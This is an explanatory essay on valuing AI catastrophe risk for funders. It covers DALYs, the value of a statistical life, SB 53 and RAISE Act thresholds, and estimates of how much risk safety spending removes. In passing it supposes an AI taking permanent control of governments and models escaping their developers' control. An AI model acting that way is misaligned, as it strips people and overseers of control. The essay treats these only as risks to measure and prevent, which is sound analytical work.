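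Analysts assign a disability weight to a state of health, whatever caused it. Dengue fever, for example, no longer has its own weight, so they use a general one for acute infections. An episode of depression that a chatbot brought on or prolonged can therefore have the same weight as any other episode of equal severity.

Counting the cases of illness is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 4 million conversations in 2025, but the number of those conversations that led to illness is unknown. If, for illustration, 1% of them led to an episode of depression with a disability weight of 0.4 that lasted six months, the total would be 40,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8,000 DALYs, equivalent to 200 deaths with 40 years of life lost in each. The 1% is a guess. To replace it with an estimate, researchers would need to compare these users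 with similar people who had not used a chatbot, because the users were already thinking about suicide or self-harm.

Even a well-measured weight covers only the loss of health. Critics say the weight for blindness is too low, because a blind person may be healthy and still find many things harder to do. After a catastrophe, grief would likewise count only if it became a recognised illness, and fear or poverty would not count at all.

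### Harms with no disability weight

An AI system that took permanent control of the world's governments without killing or injuring anyone would cause zero DALYs. The AI Impacts survey put this kind of outcome in the same question as human extinction, so its designers presumably considered the two comparable. Smaller harms are also left out, because there is no disability weight for losing your savings or your privacy, living under a government that uses AI to suppress opposition, or having courts and elections that people no longer trust.

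Converting a harm to money works best when the harm is financial. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, which makes a loss of $100 billion equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. Economists can ask people what they would pay to keep their privacy, but the answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. Probably no one could give a meaningful price for permanent human control over AI, because nobody has ever bought it or lived without it.

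The analyst can instead report these harms separately, next to the DALYs. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a database that does roughly this, the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The June 2026 version has 1,498 incidents, with separate severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democracy. Separate ratings are more informative than a single total, but a funder choosing between a programme that saves lives and one that protects elections must still weigh one against the other.

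A severity scale ranks harms without measuring the distance between them. Most people would agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss and that financial loss is worse than inconvenience, even if they could never agree on how much worse. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, built a score that starts from such an order. They used 816 annotations in which experts had recorded, for a set of AI incidents, the type of harm and the group of people it affected. The ranks belong to the groups, such as investors, workers or vulnerable people, and a type of harm scores higher when more of it falls on highly ranked groups. With M groups ranked from 1 (least severe) to M, and straight lines between the points of the team's curve, the score simplifies to:

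score = (average rank of the people harmed − 0.5) / M

In an example with three groups, ranked 1 to 3 from lowest to highest, 10% of the cases of one type of harm fall on the lowest group, 20% on the middle one and 70% on the highest. The average rank is 2.6 and the score is 0.7. Another type, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, has an average rank of 1.7 and a score of 0.4. In the real data, political and physical harms scored highest.

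The score depends on shares, so a type of harm with ten victims can score the same as one with ten million. Averaging the ranks also treats the steps between them as equal, but an ordinal scale gives only their order. A regulator could use the score to decide which harms to investigate first, but a funder could not use it to decide whether $1 billion is too much to pay to prevent a harm.

If these methods cannot price a harm, the funder can calculate how much avoiding it would have to be worth to justify the programme. Suppose a programme costs $200 million more than the benefits the analyst can price, and it also lowers the chance of permanently losing control of AI by one in a million. It is then worth funding if avoiding that loss is worth at least $200 million × 1,000,000 = $200 trillion. The funder still has to judge whether it is worth that much, but this is easier than setting a price.

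### Counting the same loss twice

The more kinds of harm an analyst includes, the easier it is to count one of them twice. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a group of hospitals, 100 patients die and insurers pay their families $200 million. An analyst who values the deaths with a VSL should not add the $200 million, because the payment only moves money from the insurers to the families. The patients' lost wages don't belong in the total either, because people who are asked what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying already consider their future income, along with everything else they would lose.

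In a catastrophe, a fall in world output adds to the harm already counted in the deaths only to the extent that survivors lose from it. If 1% of humanity died, output might fall by something like 1% simply because there were fewer workers. But the people who died would have consumed much of that output themselves, and the value of their lives already includes that consumption. Double counting is particularly tempting here because the whole fall in output looks like a separate harm.

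Property losses can also be double-counted. A factory is valuable because of what it will earn, so the analyst can count its price or its lost earnings, but not both. In the MIT database, one fire could receive ratings for property, infrastructure and financial harm, and the raters also score direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. Adding all the ratings would count parts of the fire's harm several times. The safest procedure is to list each loss with the person who bears it, and then put it in only one column.

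### Converting lives into money

The U.S. Department of Transportation has valued a statistical life at $14.2 million since March 2026, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the whole increase is due to adjustments for prices and real incomes. Multiplying the current figure by 82 million deaths gives about $1,160 trillion, roughly ten times what the world produces in a year.

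Nobody could pay $1,160 trillion, but a VSL only describes payments to avoid small risks. Gilson (2026) reports that the Stanford economist Charles Jones, using a VSL of $10 million, calculates that society would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one death. This is more than US output per person, which is about $86,000 a year. The figure of $1,160 trillion is therefore most useful when multiplied by a very small change in probability.

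The alternative is a value per life-year, which the analyst gets by dividing the VSL by the number of years an average victim would lose. With 40 years, it is $14.2 million / 40 = $355,000. The two methods give the same answer for someone with 40 years left and very different ones for the young and the old:

| Person | Years left | Value by VSL | Value by life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 75 | $14.2 million | $26.6 million |
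| Middle-aged adult | 40 | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| Elderly person | 9 | $14.2 million | $3.2 million |

If a catastrophe killed people of all ages in proportion to their numbers, the total loss would be the same whether calculated by VSL or by life-years. If an engineered virus instead killed a million people who were mostly old and had an average of ten years left to live, the loss would be $14.2 trillion by VSL and about $3.6 trillion by life-years. For a virus that mostly killed children, the life-years figure would be the larger one. DALYs also count years, so they too give more weight to the deaths of younger people.

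The value per life-year has to match how the analyst counts the years. Dividing $14.2 million by 40 undiscounted years gives $355,000 per life-year. Discounting at 3% reduces the 40 years to 23, which raises the value to about $617,000. Using this higher value with undiscounted years would overstate the loss by about 74%. Both values are far above the £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY that NICE uses, and this gap matters when choosing a threshold.

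### Changes in US practice

In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value. In February 2026, it went back to one value for all ages. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) criticises the evidence for the higher value, which came from four surveys of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys asked about deaths from illness, while the agency mostly deals with dangerous products. The policy also halved the value of reducing a person's risk when they turned 18.

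These are good objections to that estimate, but they don't show that age is irrelevant. The $26 million figure happens to be close to what the value per life-year gives for a young child. US agencies have been wary of valuing lives by age since 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caused an outcry by using a lower value for people over 65. Using one VSL for everyone avoids that argument, but it is also a choice about how to value age, because it counts the deaths of someone with nine years left to live and someone with 75 years left as equally bad.

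The EPA made a larger change in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for ozone and fine particles (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). It said the estimates were too uncertain. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that it would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits (ABC News, 2026). The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method and had also opposed the doubled value for children, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty.

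If the harm from air pollution is too uncertain to express in dollars, so is the harm from an AI catastrophe, for which the evidence is far weaker. But a programme's cost still has a number, and if the benefit beside it is left blank, people can easily read it as zero. A wide range, such as the results for all three values of p, at least shows how uncertain the benefit is.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

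Some AI laws define catastrophic harm by a number of casualties or a sum of money. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

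The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, which looks like a rather generous VSL. But an earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, had 100 people and the same $1 billion, or $10 million per person. Some of the studies that asked experts about the probability of catastrophe used definitions of the same kind, and the same division gives wildly different results:

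| Definition | People | Damage | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Parry and colleagues' outbreak question | 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
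| Forecasting Research Institute's survey | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. Each definition only marks the point at which an event is serious enough to count, so the figures make no sense as prices. In California and New York, large developers must publish a plan for managing risks above that point, assess those risks, and publish a summary of the results when they release a model. These duties are the same for a risk to 51 people as for a risk to 82 million.

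The laws also combine deaths and damage in a way that no valuation would. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would be below both limits, though at $20 million per death it would cost $1.7 billion in total. A serious injury counts as much as a death. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if even one person dies or is hurt. New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, don't put a price on the harm either, because they punish failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the published plan.

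### Whose lives count

The calculation so far counts everyone in the world, but a government might count only its own residents. The United States has about 340 million people. If the catastrophe killed 1% of people everywhere, 3.4 million Americans would die, losing 136 million life-years, compared with 3.3 billion worldwide. At $14.2 million per death, the loss would be about $48 trillion instead of $1,160 trillion. The national figure is smaller by a factor of 24 for the United States and almost 120 for the United Kingdom, which has about 69 million people.

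Counting only one country's benefits doesn't reduce the programme's cost. A programme that costs $1 billion and gives the world $12 billion in benefits would give Americans about $0.5 billion, so a US government that counted only Americans would refuse to fund it alone. Every smaller country would refuse too, if its share of the benefits matched its share of the population. They would all gain by splitting the cost, which is a standard argument for funding such programmes jointly.

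This choice matters more when more of the deaths would be abroad. Almost all the victims of a nerve agent attack on the New York subway would be in the United States, so the national and global figures would be nearly equal. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI would probably also kill people in other countries, so the global figure would be higher.

An analyst who counts harm worldwide also has to decide whether the VSL should vary by country. It is normally lower in poorer countries because it reflects what people can afford. If the analyst scaled it in proportion to income, a country with a tenth of US income would have a VSL of $1.42 million, and ten deaths there would count as much as one in the United States. Using the same value for everyone avoids this. DALYs also avoid it if the analyst uses the global life table. Turner and colleagues explain that the global table exists partly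 for this reason, since local tables would make a death in a country with low life expectancy count for less.

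## Estimating how much risk the spending removes

The funder now has a range for p and a size for the loss, and next needs to estimate how much a programme lowers p. This is usually the weakest of the three inputs. Surveys and incident records give some information about p, and life tables give the years lost per death, but no trial can measure the effect of a safety programme, and the funder can't work it out afterwards from whether the catastrophe happened.

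Analysts express the effect either as a relative reduction, which is a share of p, such as the 0.1% in the $1 billion example, or as an absolute reduction in basis points (0.01 percentage points each). A relative reduction of 0.1% is one basis point if p is 10% but only a hundredth of a basis point if p is 0.1%, so an estimate in basis points already depends on an assumption about p.

The number of basis points a project removes also depends on the other risks humanity faces. Suppose a project completely removes a 1% risk of extinction. If there are no other risks, it removes 100 basis points. If other, unrelated risks would cause extinction with 99% probability anyway, the total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of one basis point.

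### Estimating without a trial

Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews ten ways of estimating the effect. He wrote the review for SoGive, an organisation that assesses charities, some years before publishing it in July 2026, so some of its inputs are old. His figures are for extinction, which is worse than the 82 million deaths in the running example, so they don't apply directly to that example.

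An analyst can estimate the reduction directly by listing the steps through which a programme would reduce risk and putting a probability on each. For example, a hypothetical research project might have a 20% chance of producing a safety technique that works, and then a 25% chance that AI developers adopt the technique and would otherwise have had nothing like it. If the technique is relevant to a fifth of the total risk and cuts that part by a tenth, the project removes 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1% of p. As in a causal risk model, errors in the steps multiply. Sempere thinks analysts can learn something from the exercise, but warns that other people, and perhaps even the analyst, may not find the numbers convincing.

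Another option is to ask several people how much they value different programmes relative to each other. If they value programme A at five times programme B, and B at twice programme C, then A is worth ten times C. These ratios help to divide a fixed budget, but they don't show whether any of the programmes is worth its cost unless someone can estimate how much one of them reduces risk. Checklists are worse, because a programme with twice the score need not do twice as much good. Sempere is also wary of copying other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which spends around an hour on each grant.

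He is more positive about counting intermediate outputs, such as research findings or trained researchers, and about sanity bounds, which are limits beyond which the decision is obvious. For the lower bound, he imagines that all funders of work on existential risk spend all their money, a total of $3 billion to $15 billion, and eliminate a risk of 7% to 30%. That comes to about $5.4 million per basis point of risk removed, and a funder should be eager to support any programme that can reduce risk at that cost or less.

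For the upper bound, Sempere imagines 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years, on wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year, to reduce the probability of a catastrophe from 100% to 0%. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point. He would reject a programme that costs more than this, because its approach could not solve the whole problem even with all of humanity working on it. But the upper bound is more than 500 times the lower one, and most programmes probably fall between them.

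### What the AI safety community may have achieved

To get an estimate for AI safety research, Sempere works from the top down. He guesses how much the whole community of researchers has reduced the risk of extinction, then divides what the community has cost by that reduction:

cost per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) / basis points removed

With 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years, the cost is $1 billion. If they removed 20 basis points, each one cost $50 million. Sempere uses ranges instead of single numbers:

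| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk removed so far | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years | 2.3 |

The most favourable combination gives $315,000 per basis point and the least favourable gives $10.5 billion. Sempere's simulation draws random values from each range and rarely combines four extremes, so its result is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The top is still about 700 times the bottom.

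If the four inputs vary independently, the risk removed accounts for roughly two thirds of the spread in the result (on a logarithmic scale), and the number of people accounts for most of the rest. An exact figure for the risk removed would shrink the range from a factor of 700 to about 40, while exact figures for pay and careers would hardly narrow it. The risk removed is also the input with the least evidence. Sempere chose 2% as the upper limit because he was sure the true figure was below 5%, and 0.01% as the lower limit because he thought the effect was not completely insignificant. For the number of people, he started with a 2022 count of 100 to 800 and raised it to include researchers who do relevant work under another name.

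SoGive suspected that, compared with its own assumptions, the AI safety community had removed more risk, was smaller, cost more per person and had worked for less time. All of these corrections except the higher cost per person would make AI safety look cheaper.

The estimate also depends on how the results are averaged. Sempere's simulation has a median of $27 million per basis point and a mean of $94 billion, because in a few draws the community removed almost no risk and the cost per basis point became enormous. A funder with a fixed sum should average the risk removed per dollar instead of the cost per basis point. Suppose $1 million removes either 1 basis point of risk or 0.001, with equal probability. The two costs average about $500 million per basis point, but the $1 million removes about half a basis point on average, which works out to about $2 million per basis point. Averaging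 Sempere's simulation this way gives about $7.4 million per basis point.

Some published figures per basis point of risk removed are the most a funder should pay, rather than what the reduction would cost. Sempere cites a figure of $20 billion from the funder Open Philanthropy, which appears to be the most it would make sense to pay before global health programmes became the better choice. He compares this with a pair of headphones that he valued at $6,000 or more but could buy for under $500. To choose between safety programmes, a funder needs to know how much each would cost per basis point.

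Sempere also reports $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, based on the default settings of an older model that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, presented as a tool under development. The defaults are illustrative values for comparing causes, not measurements. The conversion also looks wrong. Sempere gives the underlying defaults as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, each basis point would cost $133 million to $333 million.

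### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, commissioned models that stop at an intermediate output, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). A year of work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic is more relevant. Later years count for less, because people may leave the field and because the models give more weight to research done sooner.

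A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it. Suppose that six students on a $200,000 course go on to careers worth 5 QARYs each, but four of them would have done so anyway. The course adds 2 × 5 = 10 QARYs, or 50 per $1 million. These are some of the results for real programmes, including two events at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
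|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

A $5,200 social event seems unlikely to add 150 years of research. Even if it does, a funder with $1 billion could not pay for 190,000 more and expect the same result from each. CAIS itself cautions that the ranking could change with the size of the budget.

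The ranking of student and professional programmes also depends on when research is most useful. CAIS treats research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, because early work shapes a young field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, because later researchers can study more advanced AI, one year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year of research eight years from now. A project abstract from the Future of Life Institute addresses a similar choice, favouring direct safety work if human-level AI comes soon and theory and capacity building if it comes late.

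The weights are mostly guesses. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which presents the student models, describes most of its assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and later adjusted for consistency. The models also assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists.

The largest gap is in estimating how many QARYs it takes to remove one basis point of risk. Sempere's inputs imply that the safety community has worked between 900 and 70,000 person-years and removed between 1 and 200 basis points. At the extremes, removing one basis point takes either 4.5 person-years or 70,000. CAIS deliberately left out this conversion because it would have required strong assumptions, so its models are more useful for comparing two training programmes than for deciding whether to fund either.

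### AI safety against preparing for a loss of industry

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates the effect of spending on humanity's future. It compares AI safety with preparing for a global loss of electricity and industry, which an extreme solar storm or a cyberattack could cause. The preparations are backup radio, instructions for farming and making tools without industry, and government plans. All four authors had links to research on this kind of disaster, and the lead author's organisation, ALLFED, works on it. Two of the four had also published on AI safety.

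The team built two models. The first combines the lead author's estimates with a poll at a conference on effective altruism in 2018, and the second uses Anders Sandberg's estimates. Multiplying the averages shows roughly how the main part of each model works:

| Average input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
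| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Long-term potential saved, in basis points | 48 | 0.38 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Cost per basis point | $0.6 million | $130 million |

The second price is about 200 times the first. Much of the difference comes from how well people thought the preparation would work, which is again the effect of the spending. The poll was also crude, because participants chose between broad ranges and the team recorded every answer of 10% to 100% as 30%.

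For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted an earlier model by other researchers and asked what one more dollar would achieve after the first $3 billion. Their 90% range, converted to the same unit, runs from $20 million to $12.5 billion per basis point. A computer then drew 32,000 combinations of all the inputs and compared the two causes:

| Money spent on preparing for a loss of industry | Model 1: value relative to AI safety | Model 2: value relative to AI safety |
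|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times (over 99% sure it is better) | 20 times (99%) |
| The average dollar | 100 times (95%) | 0.2 times (76%) |
| The last dollar of the programme | 20 times (88%) | 0.05 times (50%) |

In the second model, the average dollar is probably better than a dollar spent on AI safety, even though its mean value is only a fifth as high. AI safety has the higher mean because it has a small chance of a very large effect.

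The percentages cover only uncertainty in the inputs, and the models themselves could be wrong. The team had to move seven inputs in the first model, or four in the second, to their pessimistic ends before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. It did not run the same test on the AI safety inputs.

ALLFED has since accepted that its figure for the next dollar is out of date because it has spent more money. It also expects AI safety to receive far more than $3 billion, and thinks the comparison has not changed much overall.

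### The next dollar and the average dollar

The rows of that table differ because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of total spending buys the same amount of safety. If the benefit of spending S dollars is k × ln(S), the next dollar is worth k/S. ALLFED had spent about $100,000 on this work, so the next dollar was worth 300 times as much as the 30 millionth, and about 50 times as much as the average dollar in between. The 5,000 in the table is therefore a comparison between the next dollar in a nearly empty field and the next dollar in one where $3 billion has already been spent.

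A funder deciding whether to add money needs to know the marginal effect, which is what the additional money would achieve. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes an illustration in which the first percentage point of existential risk costs $10 billion to remove and the next costs $100 billion. The average cost over both points is $550 million per basis point, but the second point costs $1 billion per basis point. Sempere's top-down estimate is an average over everything the community has done, so it could be too optimistic for new money, or too pessimistic if most of the past spending went on early work that achieved little.

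The newer model behind Rethink Priorities' fund for donors accounts for diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says the model allocates money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's marginal value after each step. The decline is expressed as a multiplier, so at 0.5 another dollar buys half as much as the first one did, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. Rethink Priorities based the shape of the decline on its own assessments and those of outside experts and fund managers. It still lists the amount of extinction risk that a programme can remove as an uncertain assumption.

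### What would have happened anyway

The funder also has to subtract any risk reduction that would have happened without the money. Suppose a project removes one basis point of risk, but there is a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for it. In that case, the other funder can spend the money on something else, perhaps a project that removes half a basis point. The expected effect of the grant is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 basis points. Rethink Priorities expects this problem to be smaller in small fields, where fewer funders are likely to step in, but it has little data on what they would do. AI developers may also adopt a safeguard without a grant, because of a law or an embarrassing incident.

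Sometimes one result requires several programmes. Sam Holton notes that training programmes for AI safety researchers at different stages are complements, so their costs per researcher are not directly comparable. Suppose an introductory camp and an advanced course together produce ten researchers, and neither produces any alone. Removing either one loses all ten, so an analyst who credits each with its full effect will count twenty researchers.

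Shapley values solve this by averaging what each programme adds over every order in which the programmes could have joined. The camp adds nothing if it comes first and ten researchers if it comes second, so it gets credit for five, and so does the course. Sempere considers exact Shapley values even less feasible than trials, because they require considering still more hypothetical scenarios, and suggests reducing the credit when a result needs many people. But if the camp will go ahead regardless, a funder deciding whether to fund the course should count all ten researchers, because all ten depend on that decision.

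### Programmes that raise the risk

The range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point leaves out the possibility that the spending makes a catastrophe more likely. Sempere takes that possibility seriously but models only the positive part of the community's effect. People worried about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their success attracted competitors. Warnings that AI will be powerful can also attract people who want that power. A funder could respond by choosing research that seems unlikely to do harm, such as studying what happens inside AI models. The funder could also argue that AI now gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference.

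The older Rethink Priorities model has default settings for a large project against AI misalignment that include harm. They give a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect. If it does have one, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it does harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit. Writing R for the reduction in risk when the project helps, the expected reduction is:

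0.027 × (0.7 × R − 0.3 × 0.3 × R) = 0.0165 × R

Ignoring the harm would give 0.0189 × R, so the correction is modest. Rethink Priorities' newer model has a setting that multiplies harms by five, for funders who are especially unwilling to cause harm. Applying that setting to the older defaults lowers the result to 0.0068 × R. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the result would be negative.

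One programme can also harm others. Rethink Priorities notes that one bad action in AI policy could damage the prospects of other groups trying to influence the same government. Its model leaves this out, and doesn't distinguish a programme that becomes less likely to succeed as it grows from one that becomes more likely to backfire. Preparing for a disaster can also do harm, because people who know about a backup plan may do less to prevent the disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues allow for this but set the average effect at zero, partly because a backup plan might also deter an attacker.

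### Evidence that could narrow the range

Researchers can measure safeguards directly, for example by hiring people to attack an AI system and recording the share of attempts the safeguard stops. How much that share changes p depends on the number of attempts and each one's chance of success. Suppose each attempt to cause a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of success, and a safeguard stops 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With 100 independent attempts, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 1%. With 10,000 attempts, it falls from almost 100% to 63%. The safeguard therefore removes about nine tenths of the risk in the first case but little more than a third in the second, and it would remove less if attackers learned to avoid it.

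Forecasts conditional on a policy come closer to the quantity the funder needs. In the 2025 study of AI and biology, the experts' median estimate of epidemic risk was more than two thirds lower when they assumed the safeguards were in place, but nobody has checked whether the safeguards would reduce the risk that much. A forecast of risk under a strict law also differs from a forecast of the law's effect, because governments may pass strict laws after frightening incidents, when the risk is already high. Forecasters could instead predict outcomes that will be known within a year or two, such as how many developers adopt a safeguard after a grant. Funders could then give more weight to the forecasters who had been right.

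For training programmes, Sempere suggests comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. The samples would be small. If 10 of 20 accepted applicants and 7 of 20 rejected ones were working in AI safety five years later, the difference could easily be due to chance. Combining several years of applicants would help.

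A funder can also pay in stages and revise the estimate after each one. The invented research project had a 20% chance of producing a technique that works, and its expected effect was 0.1% of p. If the technique works, the estimate rises to 0.5% of p. Suppose the whole project costs $100 million, and the first $10 million is enough to find out whether the technique works. A funder who pays the other $90 million only if it does will spend 10 + 0.2 × 90 = $28 million on average, for the same expected reduction in risk. The saving depends on the first stage producing a reliable result, which is more likely for a technique that researchers can attack in a laboratory than for a campaign to change a law.

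## Computing a cost per life-year and choosing a threshold

The funder can now put the pieces together. Without the programme, the expected number of deaths is p × 82 million, and the programme removes a thousandth of that. At p = 1%, it averts 0.01 × 0.001 × 82 million = 820 expected deaths. Dividing $1 billion by 820 gives about $1.2 million per death, and dividing again by 40 years gives $30,500 per life-year. Every DALY in the example comes from early death, so this is also the cost per DALY. For any value of p:

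cost per DALY = $1 billion / (p × 0.001 × 82 million × 40) = $305 / p

| p | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82 | $12.2 million | $305,000 |
| 1% | 820 | $1.2 million | $30,500 |
| 10% | 8,200 | $122,000 | $3,050 |

At p = 1%, the programme saves 820 lives in expectation, but it has only a one in 100,000 chance of saving 82 million people and otherwise saves nobody.

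Whether $1.2 million per death averted is cost-effective depends on the threshold. At a VSL of $10 million, a round figure for the United States, the programme passes if p is above about 0.12%. People often say that the best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. The programme fails by that standard because it costs $12,200 per death averted even if the catastrophe is certain (p = 100%).

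If the catastrophe instead killed all 8.2 billion people, every cost in the table would be a hundred times lower. At p = 1%, the programme would cost $12,200 per death and $305 per DALY, and it would meet the $5,000 test once p was above 2.4%. But p is now the probability of extinction, which is presumably lower than the probability of losing 1% of humanity. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above 2.4%. The forecasting tournaments gave at most 0.35% to about 800 million deaths by 2030, which is well below 2.4%, though over a shorter period.

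### Break-even probability

The funder can also run the calculation backwards. Instead of choosing a value of p and finding the cost, they choose a threshold and find the p at which the programme only just meets it:

break-even p = programme cost / (deaths × share of p removed × threshold per death)

With a threshold of $10 million, the break-even probability is $1 billion / (82 million × 0.001 × $10 million), or 0.12%. Someone who thinks p is 0.5% and someone who thinks it is 20% can agree to fund the programme without resolving their disagreement, because both estimates are above 0.12%. If the threshold were $1 million, the break-even probability would be 1.2%, which is between their estimates, so they would have to resolve their disagreement about p.

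The break-even probability depends on the other inputs, above all on the share of p removed. If the programme removes 0.01% of p instead of 0.1%, the break-even probability at a VSL of $10 million rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. One way to avoid this dependence is to calculate the value of removing one basis point of risk, which requires neither p nor the share removed. For a catastrophe that would kill 82 million people, removing one basis point averts 8,200 expected deaths, worth $82 billion at $10 million per death and $41 million at $5,000. For extinction, the figures are $8.2 trillion and $4.1 billion.

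Sempere's top-down estimate for the AI safety community was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of extinction risk averted. That whole range is below $4.1 billion, so if it is right, the community's work so far has been more cost-effective than charities that save a life for $5,000, even counting only people alive today. The $1 billion programme costs $10 billion per basis point at p = 1%, which is above Sempere's range. Its poor result therefore depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% relative reduction in risk, which is only a round figure. Sempere's range is too uncertain to show that a real programme would do better.

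### What a threshold can mean

According to *On what basis are medical cost-effectiveness thresholds set?*, countries' thresholds for health spending range from $4,419 per QALY in Thailand to $173,971 in Norway, in 2015 dollars adjusted for local prices. If we treat a QALY gained as equal to a DALY averted, which is close enough when the harm consists of deaths, the programme's break-even p is 6.9% at the Thai threshold and 0.18% at the Norwegian one. Some of the difference between thresholds is due to wealth. But thresholds can also be set to answer different questions, and the answers can differ widely even within one country.

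The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a threshold based on willingness to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses it this way and builds a model of national spending on it. Applying a VSL to a catastrophe requires assuming that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that people behave as if it were. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she looks at US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She generously puts the total at $3 billion, and roughly guesses that it halved the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying the country or a large part of it, from 2.4 to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million for 340 million people, or about 4,080 fewer expected deaths. The government therefore paid about $0.75 million per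 American life saved, less than a tenth of the usual VSL.

If $0.75 million is what society will really pay, the break-even p for the $1 billion programme rises from 0.12% to 1.6%.

Spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence of what people want, though. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it. Voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and each country has a reason to let others pay.

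A second kind of threshold is the opportunity cost, meaning what the same money would achieve in its next best use. If a health service has a fixed budget, paying for one treatment means giving up another. Suppose a new treatment costs £25,000 per QALY, and the care given up to fund it would have produced a QALY for every £15,000. Spending £1 million on the new treatment then gains 40 QALYs and loses about 67, so patients as a whole are worse off, even if the public would have paid £25,000 for each QALY gained. *The marginal benefits of healthcare spending in the Netherlands* notes that estimates of willingness to pay tend to be higher than estimates of opportunity cost.

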